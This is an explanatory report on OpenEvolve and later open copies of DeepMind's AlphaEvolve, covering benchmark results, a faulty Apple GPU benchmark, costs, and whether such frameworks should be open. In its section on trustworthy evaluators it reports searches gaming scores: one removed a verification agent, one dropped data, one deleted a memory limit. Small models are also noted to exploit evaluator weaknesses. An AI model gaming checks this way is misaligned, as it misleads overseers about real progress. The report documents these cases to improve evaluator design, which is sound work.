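The best program came from GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model. On the small networks used in the search, this program reduced the number of operations by a factor of about 1.15. On medium networks, which the search had never used, the factor was about 47. Compared with two stronger cotengra methods, the factors were 5.6 and 6.6. On large networks, the program took too long to finish. The time limit had ruled out programs that were slow on small networks, but the score did not reward programs for staying fast on larger ones.

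Searching on large networks instead did not solve this, as the resulting programs needed about 1.7 times as many operations as the low-compute cotengra method. Results also varied between runs. The researchers repeated the search on small networks 20 times at each of three reasoning levels, and only some runs beat the baseline.

Hoppe and colleagues conclude that they did not find a significantly new algorithm. The program had grown from four lines to 164, but its overall method was decades old. They knew of no theoretical justification for its one unusual feature, a formula for weighing possible steps, and write that they might have taken it for an error if the program had not performed well.

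OpenEvolve did well in the other study, in which Sadalski and colleagues compared it with their own system, AutoAssumption, and with AIDE, another program that searches over code. All three used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to improve a method for shrinking a language model's working memory. Each could test ten algorithms, and the researchers repeated each search three times.

| System | Average best score | Standard deviation |
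|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 79.7 | 1.39 |
| AutoAssumption | 79.3 | 0.75 |
| AIDE | 78.5 | 4.09 |

The scores measure how well models answer questions about long texts after their memory has shrunk. All three systems clearly improved on the starting method, which scored 72.9. The difference between OpenEvolve and AutoAssumption is too small to matter, since the choice of questions alone introduces an error of about 0.5 points. OpenEvolve made much of its progress early, reaching 76.1 after two algorithms. AutoAssumption improved more slowly at first, but it changes one stated assumption at a time, which makes it easier to tell why an algorithm improved.

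### The Apple GPU kernel

One of the OpenEvolve project's own results turned out to be wrong. The project reported that OpenEvolve had improved a GPU kernel (a small program that runs on the graphics processor) for Apple computers, raising a language model's decoding speed, the rate at which it produces text, by 12.5% on average.

In January 2026, a bug report showed that the benchmark had run the original kernel instead of the evolved one, so the reported gain could not have come from the evolved code. It may have been variation between measurements. After the benchmark was fixed, the best of 25 iterations was 3.2% slower than the baseline.

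A run of 25 iterations is short, so the corrected result does not rule out a faster kernel, but it leaves the original claim unsupported. Two simple checks could have exposed the fault. The first is to compare the original kernel with itself, which would have shown how much the measurements vary. The second is to benchmark a deliberately broken kernel, which should fail unless the benchmark is not running it.

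### What changes during a run

Even when the evaluator works, much of a run produces nothing useful. Cheng and colleagues had a language model classify 420 records of failures. About a third involved programs that crashed, did not fit the evaluator or exceeded a time or memory limit. In roughly half, the programs ran but the search made no progress. Some edits only renamed variables or added logging, and one search kept switching between two approaches.

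*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examines whole runs in more detail. Its dataset, EvoTrace, contains 121 runs from four frameworks, including 44 from OpenEvolve. The tasks are six mathematical problems and ten programming contests, and a typical run has 100 iterations.

The researchers used a language model to sort every edit into one or more of nine types. The most common was parameter tuning, which changes numbers in the program but not its method. Edits that added or removed a software library were rare but had the highest odds ratio for improving the score, at 3.6, while changes to the main algorithm had an odds ratio of 1.6. These results are pooled across frameworks, and the breakdown by framework includes only two OpenEvolve runs.

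The searches also repeated themselves. In the median run, about 30% of added lines restored something that an ancestor of the program had deleted. One OpenEvolve run replaced a cooling rate of 0.99992 with 0.99988, restored the old line four iterations later, then deleted it and restored it again. The paper's main text describes the restored lines as exact copies, but according to its appendix, the 30% also includes lines that differ only in their numbers, as well as changes to comments and spacing. Restoring a line can also be sensible if the code around it has changed, so the 30% does not directly measure wasted work.

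If so many edits only adjust numbers, a conventional tuning method might do the same job with fewer attempts. To test this, Pelleriti and colleagues treated a program p as a structure s with numerical settings θ, so that p = s(θ). They took programs from the middle of a run, kept s fixed and searched for better values of θ. The tuning gap,

Δ = best score of the full run − best score from tuning θ,

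shows how much the full run achieved beyond tuning that one program.

The researchers used Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of how the settings affect the score and uses it to choose the next values to try. Each program got 24 trials, the first eight of them random. Tuning improved 22 of 36 programs. In 13 of the 15 cases where the researchers compared the result with the full run, tuning matched or beat the run's final score. In one case, tuning raised the score to 0.886, compared with 0.521 for the full run.

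These figures suggest stopping a mathematical search earlier and tuning its best program by conventional means. They don't show that tuning can replace evolution, because evolution had produced the programs that the researchers tuned. The figures are also pooled, so they don't show how often tuning would match OpenEvolve in particular.

Pelleriti and colleagues report OpenEvolve's results on the programming contests separately. The search used public test cases, and the researchers then scored the programs on private ones. Of nine runs, four improved on both sets, three improved on the public tests but got worse on the private ones, and two did not change on the private tests. On the contest site's rating scale, one program gained 1,735 points on the private tests and another lost 1,995.

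### What a trustworthy evaluator needs

A search that tries hundreds of programs is likely to find any easy way to raise the score, whether or not the user intended it. When Berkeley researchers evolved a team of AI agents, the evaluator deducted points for several kinds of failure, including verification failures. One candidate removed the agent that did the verification, which ended those deductions, but the team's success rate on programming tasks was 30%, compared with 40% for the starting program. An evaluator should therefore measure the final outcome directly wherever possible.

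The evaluator should also check that each answer is complete. In the expert-balancing task, one program achieved an excellent balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts, so the researchers then required at least one copy of every expert. In the cloud-transfer task, a program left out some of the data to cut costs by 90%.

The model produced the program that left out data by rewriting an entire file, although it was meant to change only one function. In another OpenEvolve run, where the task was to place models on processors, a full rewrite deleted the variable that held the memory limit. The program caught the resulting error and carried on without a limit. Cheng and colleagues recommend search-and-replace edits, with fixed constraints kept outside the evolve block. But OpenEvolve's editing function has not always enforced the block's boundaries, so the user should also reject any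 program whose protected code has changed. Storing the limits and checks in the evaluator is safer still, because a candidate cannot edit them there.

On one programming contest, Pelleriti and colleagues found that 20% of the changed lines only adjusted earlier numbers when a model edited parts of the program, compared with 2% when it wrote out the whole program. This suggests that small edits favour tuning over new ideas, though the result comes from a single task. Full rewrites with strict checks are an alternative when a search gets stuck.

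The formula for the score needs as much care as the checks. In the table-reordering task, the goal is to arrange data so that a language model can reuse more of its earlier work. The October evaluator gave equal weight to the share of text reused, h, and to the running time of the reordering program, t seconds:

score = 0.5h + 0.5/(1 + t).

Under this formula, cutting the time from three seconds to one is worth as much as raising h by 25 percentage points. The December version changed the weights to 0.95 and 0.05, which reduced the value of that time saving to about 1.3 points. With the new weights, a search gains much less by sacrificing quality for speed.

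Speed measurements also vary with the hardware and whatever else is running. If the evaluator measures each program only once, a program with a lucky result can enter the archive and influence later prompts. Cheng and colleagues recommend keeping other work off the machine and using the median of several measurements.

Finally, the user needs test cases that the search never uses. They should include the kinds of input the program will receive in practice, such as the large tensor networks on which the German program failed. The evaluator must not return their scores or error messages to the model, even as artifacts. The user should also run them only at the end, because repeatedly using their scores to choose between runs makes the tests part of the search.

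## How quickly and cheaply did the method spread beyond DeepMind?

Sharma released a working imitation of AlphaEvolve six days after DeepMind announced the original. At the 2025 prices listed in his project, the model calls for an 800-iteration run would have cost between $8 and $40 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest commercial model on the list, and up to $480 with the most expensive. Newer models have since lowered the minimum cost. Other developers have built frameworks that need fewer attempts or can use cheaper models. The code around the language model spread easily, but strong models, good evaluators and skill in framing problems did not come with it.

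### The first week

Novikov and colleagues announced AlphaEvolve on 14 May 2025. Sharma created the GitHub repository for *OpenEvolve* the next day and presented a working release on Hacker News on 20 May. By 4 June, 2,152 GitHub users had starred, or bookmarked, the repository, and it had 230 forks, which are copies that people can develop themselves. These counts measure interest more than use. The Apache 2.0 licence allows companies to modify the code and include it in their own products.

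### What a run cost

A reader on Hacker News asked how many tokens the 800 versions of the packing program had taken. Tokens are the short pieces of text that language models read and write, and providers charge by the token. codelion replied that his account showed about 3 million, including "quite a few runs of various experiments". The account was with OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models.

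Even if all 3 million tokens had gone into the 800 iterations, each iteration would have used only 3,750 on average. That is low for prompts that contain several complete programs, so the total may leave out calls he made through other services.

The project's documentation, *OpenEvolve*, later estimated the cost per iteration for several models. The last column of this table shows those estimates multiplied by 800. All prices are historical.

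| Model | Cost per iteration (2025 estimate) | 800 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $0.01–0.05 | $8–40 |
| o3-mini | $0.03–0.12 | $24–96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.08–0.30 | $64–240 |
| o3 | $0.15–0.60 | $120–480 |

The run Sharma announced used Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, neither of which is on the list, so the table gives only a plausible range for what he paid.

Costs in October 2026 were lower. *AgenticEvolve* ran OpenEvolve with three models that cost $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.47 to $0.60 per million output tokens. A run of 180 iterations cost between $0.48 and $3.06 on average, depending on the model and the task. At the same rate, 800 iterations would cost about $2 to $14, roughly a third of the 2025 estimate for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the comparison is only rough because the tasks were different.

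At these token prices, Sharma's 3 million tokens would cost at most $1.80. A modern run costs more because newer models often reason at length before they answer. One of the three models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, wrote an average of 15,000 to 27,000 tokens per request, at least four times Sharma's average for a whole iteration.

### Why AlphaEvolve was easy to copy

DeepMind withheld its code but published much of the design, including the main loop, the contents of the prompts and the format for edits. Later developers could adopt these details directly. *ShinkaEvolve*, for example, credits the AlphaEvolve paper for its search-and-replace format and the comment lines that mark the evolve block.

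The parts of AlphaEvolve that DeepMind described only briefly used older techniques. MAP-Elites dates from 2015, and *CodeEvolve* traces its island design to work from 1990. DeepMind had also published an earlier system, FunSearch, which used a language model to improve programs on separate islands. Sharma did not have to invent these techniques, but he did have to work out how to combine them.

He also did not need to train a model. OpenEvolve's launch instructions ask only for Python and a key to a commercial language-model service.

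Circle packings are also quick to check, and DeepMind had published its score and a picture of its arrangement. Anyone copying the system therefore knew that a packing better than the human record existed, and could tell when a run had reached it.

### Later frameworks

Sakana AI, a Japanese company, released ShinkaEvolve in September 2025 to reduce the number of programs a search has to test. It changed how the framework chooses parents. A program's chance of selection is proportional to

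w = s × 1/(1 + N),

where N is the number of offspring the program already has and s is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with its score. A program with the median score has s = 0.5. If it has no offspring, its weight is 0.5. If it has four, its weight is 0.1, so the search is five times less likely to choose it. This moves effort towards good programs that the search has not yet tried to improve.

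ShinkaEvolve also compares each proposed program with those already on its island. If the proposal is more than 95% similar to one of them by a numerical measure, a language model judges whether the difference is meaningful. If it isn't, the framework can reject the proposal without testing it. ShinkaEvolve learns during the run which language models produce the largest improvements and calls them more often.

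*ShinkaEvolve*, Sakana AI's announcement, describes the framework as orders of magnitude more efficient than earlier methods because it reached its packing result within 150 evaluations. The runs reported for OpenEvolve took 460 and 800 iterations, only about three to five times as many, and DeepMind did not publish a figure for AlphaEvolve. ShinkaEvolve's prompt also recommended SLSQP, so the search rules do not account for all of the efficiency. In Sakana AI's own tests, rejecting near-copies improved the search substantially, but adding the language model's judgement helped little.

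CodeEvolve, from researchers in Brazil and the United States, evolves prompts as well as programs. A language model rewrites the prompts, and each prompt gets the score of the best program it has led to. When CodeEvolve refines a strong program, it also shows the model several of that program's ancestors so the model can build on the changes that worked.

CodeEvolve's most important test for the spread of the method used Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters. With it, CodeEvolve passed AlphaEvolve's packing score after about 900 calls, which cost about $6. With Gemini 2.5 models, it needed about 400 calls and $35. *CodeEvolve* calls the saving roughly an order of magnitude, but these figures give a factor of about six. Each call to the open model was about 13 times cheaper, but the search needed more than twice as many calls.

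The framework still mattered with this model. In three runs each with Qwen3-Coder-30B, OpenEvolve's best packing scored 2.6245 and ShinkaEvolve's 2.6155, both below AlphaEvolve.

*LEVI* (Tanveer, 2026) cuts costs by giving different jobs to different models. A small model makes about 90% of the changes, which are mostly local refinements. At intervals, or when progress stops, LEVI gives a larger model good programs from several different families and prompts it to propose one that belongs to none of them. LEVI also starts with a set of deliberately different programs, whereas OpenEvolve starts with one.

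Tanveer tested LEVI on seven of the Berkeley systems problems and got the best score on six. LEVI cost $12.50 on transaction scheduling and $4.50 on each of the other six problems, compared with $15 to $30 for published runs of other frameworks. He describes LEVI as 3.3 to 6.7 times cheaper, but on transaction scheduling it was only 1.6 times cheaper. Over all seven problems, LEVI cost $39.50 and the others $140, making LEVI about 3.5 times cheaper.

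These totals don't show how much LEVI's search rules contributed, because the published runs used GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro for every change. In a blog post, also titled *LEVI*, Tanveer reports a fairer test in which each framework used the same small Qwen model for 750 successful evaluations. The table gives average scores over three runs (higher is better).

| Task | LEVI | OpenEvolve | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
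| Transaction scheduling | 64.9 | 59.9 | 54.4 |
| Spot instances | 44.9 | 43.2 | 37.5 |

On the spot-instance task, LEVI came close to its final score after about 50 evaluations, while OpenEvolve needed more than 600 to approach the same level. OpenEvolve also produced many broken programs with this model, even after Tanveer shortened its prompts. OpenEvolve's design may suit stronger models better.

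AgenticEvolve, from October 2026, assigns each island an agent, a language model that can use tools. The agent keeps a continuous record of its work and, unlike the model in OpenEvolve, can write and run its own experiments before it submits a program.

One task was to pack items into bins of capacity 150 as they arrive, using as few bins as possible. The items range in size from 20 to 100. The starting rule, Best Fit, puts each item in the fullest bin that has room for it. An agent simulated 400 sequences and found that 58% of the wasted space was in bins with less than 20 units left, which no item can fill. It then estimated U(L), the space that a bin with L units left will eventually waste, and placed each item of size s in the bin with the highest value of

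U(L) − U(L − s).

This favours the bin where the item reduces the expected waste most. Suppose U is 9 for bins with 30 or 40 units left. An item of size 30 fills the first bin exactly and reduces its expected waste from 9 to 0. In the second bin, it leaves a useless gap of 10, so the expected waste rises from 9 to 10. On test cases the agent had not seen, its first submission used 5.39% more bins than a theoretical minimum, down from 6.55%.

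Across the three models, AgenticEvolve's final programs averaged an excess of 3.4% to 4.5%, compared with 5.5% to 6.1% for OpenEvolve's. With the experiments disabled, AgenticEvolve's results did not differ significantly from OpenEvolve's, so most of the improvement came from the experiments.

With two of three models, AgenticEvolve reached OpenEvolve's final quality for $0.08 to $0.19, less than a third of the cost of a complete OpenEvolve run. With the third, GLM-5.3-Flash, the two systems produced results of similar quality at the same cost.

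### AlphaEvolve as a commercial service

DeepMind's own system reached the public later. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) announced a private preview on 9 December 2025, almost seven months after OpenEvolve's release. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) announced general availability on 9 July 2026.

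Google Cloud customers can now run experiments of up to 100,000 programs, according to the company's *AlphaEvolve API reference*. The default is 100 programs, with up to 30 in progress at once and a limit of seven days per experiment. The reference lists only Gemini models, and the default model has been Gemini 4 Argon since 26 October 2026. Google Cloud's *Use AlphaEvolve* now includes circle packing among its examples for new users.

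It is hard to tell whether Google's official AlphaEvolve service works better than OpenEvolve. The announcement includes no price or independent benchmarks, and all its performance figures come from Google or its customers, according to InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026). The article names OpenEvolve as an open-source alternative for teams that want to experiment without Google's platform.

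### What did not spread with the framework

Much of the work in the customers' projects was evaluating candidate programs, and OpenEvolve does not come with evaluators like theirs. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius report that Klarna, a payments company, doubled the throughput of one of its largest machine-learning training pipelines after testing nearly 6,000 programs over three weeks. That many calls to Gemini 2.5 Flash would cost only $60 to $300 by OpenEvolve's 2025 estimate. But a competitor could not repeat the search without access to Klarna's pipeline, and running thousands of tests on it probably cost far more than the model calls. Oak Ridge National Laboratory tested its candidate programs on Frontier, one of the world's most powerful supercomputers.

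Expertise is also hard to copy. InfoQ quotes a practitioner who studied several of these systems and concluded that the results nearly always depended on "very well designed environments". *ShinkaEvolve* lists the need for human expertise in specifying tasks as one of the framework's limitations. Users can learn some of this from OpenEvolve's documentation, but they still have to know which constraints matter and how a program might score well without solving the task.

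DeepMind's methods have also changed since AlphaEvolve. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, November 2026) describes using teams of agents with formal verification, which checks mathematically that a result is correct. Shirobokov also co-wrote the AlphaEvolve paper. A framework that copies the 2025 design does not provide this combination.

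### Dependence on the companies that own the models

Sharma's first runs of OpenEvolve relied on Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, which he used over the internet, so either company could have refused him access, raised prices or withdrawn a model. In practice, no single company had much control, because OpenEvolve works with many providers and a user can switch by changing a few lines in the settings file.

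Open-weight models weaken that control further, because a developer cannot withdraw copies that users have already downloaded. CodeEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's packing with an open-weight model, and Tanveer ran his controlled comparison on a model he hosted himself.

The evidence is weaker for problems other than packing circles in a square. In the main results of *CodeEvolve*, Qwen3-Coder-30B matched or beat AlphaEvolve on three of nine problems, and the Gemini models did so on five. Qwen and Gemini both fell well short of AlphaEvolve on the two autocorrelation problems, which involve finding functions with certain extreme properties. Another project, ThetaEvolve, beat AlphaEvolve on one of these with an open model of only 8 billion parameters, but it also trained the model during the search. CodeEvolve's developers could not afford the computing infrastructure for that. New open models also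 depend on the few organisations that can afford to train them and choose to release them.

Tanveer found that small models also write broken code more often and are more likely to exploit weaknesses in an evaluator. Their low price makes up for this only if tests are quick, since a user can then tolerate many failed attempts.

### How far does the case generalise?

OpenEvolve is a single, unusually favourable example. Developers announce successful copies, but someone who tries for a month and fails usually publishes nothing. Even OpenEvolve succeeded on only one of AlphaEvolve's easier results. DeepMind had also chosen to publish a detailed paper, and imitators would have less to work from if a laboratory kept its design secret.

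The speed of testing also matters. At about 0.6 seconds each, 800 tests of Sharma's packing program would take eight minutes. If each test took an hour, running them in sequence would take more than a month. If each required a laboratory experiment, materials and staff could cost far more than the model calls, and a free framework would remove only a small part of the expense.

Some goals have no reliable automatic test. InfoQ quotes a developer who points out that most commercial software implements business rules with unclear criteria for success. A team can copy the search loop in a week and still have no score for it to improve. The OpenEvolve case is therefore evidence of rapid spread mainly for methods that apply available models to problems with reliable tests that are easy to run.

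### Should such frameworks be open?

Developers of open frameworks argue that access to the method should not depend on working for a large company. Sakana AI's announcement, *ShinkaEvolve*, criticises methods that need thousands of attempts as "slow, expensive, and inaccessible to many". *CodeEvolve* adds that AlphaEvolve's closed code and proprietary models make its results hard to reproduce. Tanveer, whose aim is more commercial, suggests that if searches become cheap enough, a company could improve its scheduling algorithm every night to suit its own machines and traffic, instead of using the same one as everyone else.

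Open code also lets outsiders find mistakes. The error in OpenEvolve's Apple GPU benchmark, for example, became known through a public bug report. Users of Google's service cannot inspect its selection rules in the same way. A company can also keep its code private by running OpenEvolve with a local model on its own computers. Customers of Google's service can run the evaluator themselves, but they still have to send Google the program they want to improve.

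Although the code is free, *ShinkaEvolve* warns that the cost of model calls could shut some people out. Most researchers in rich countries can afford a run that costs a few dollars, but a serious project may need many runs, stronger models and expensive tests.

The paper's discussion of ethics does not mention misuse, a more serious concern. OpenEvolve searches for whatever the evaluator rewards, so someone could use it to improve malicious software if they could test the results automatically. Google can suspend a cloud customer, and other companies can refuse requests to their models, but neither measure can stop someone who runs an open framework with a downloaded model.

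The same tools can also speed up AI development. Sakana AI used ShinkaEvolve to find a new formula for balancing work among a language model's experts during training. The search took only 30 iterations on a small model, and the formula also improved results on a larger one. Open access lets small laboratories make and check such advances, but it also makes the work harder for governments or safety researchers to follow.

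Keeping AlphaEvolve's code private did little to stop the method from spreading, since one developer wrote a usable substitute in less than a week. Withholding the design too might have delayed him longer, but it would also have made DeepMind's results harder to assess. Restricting access to strong models or sensitive testing facilities would probably have more effect than keeping a search loop secret, although open-weight models make restrictions on model access harder to enforce.
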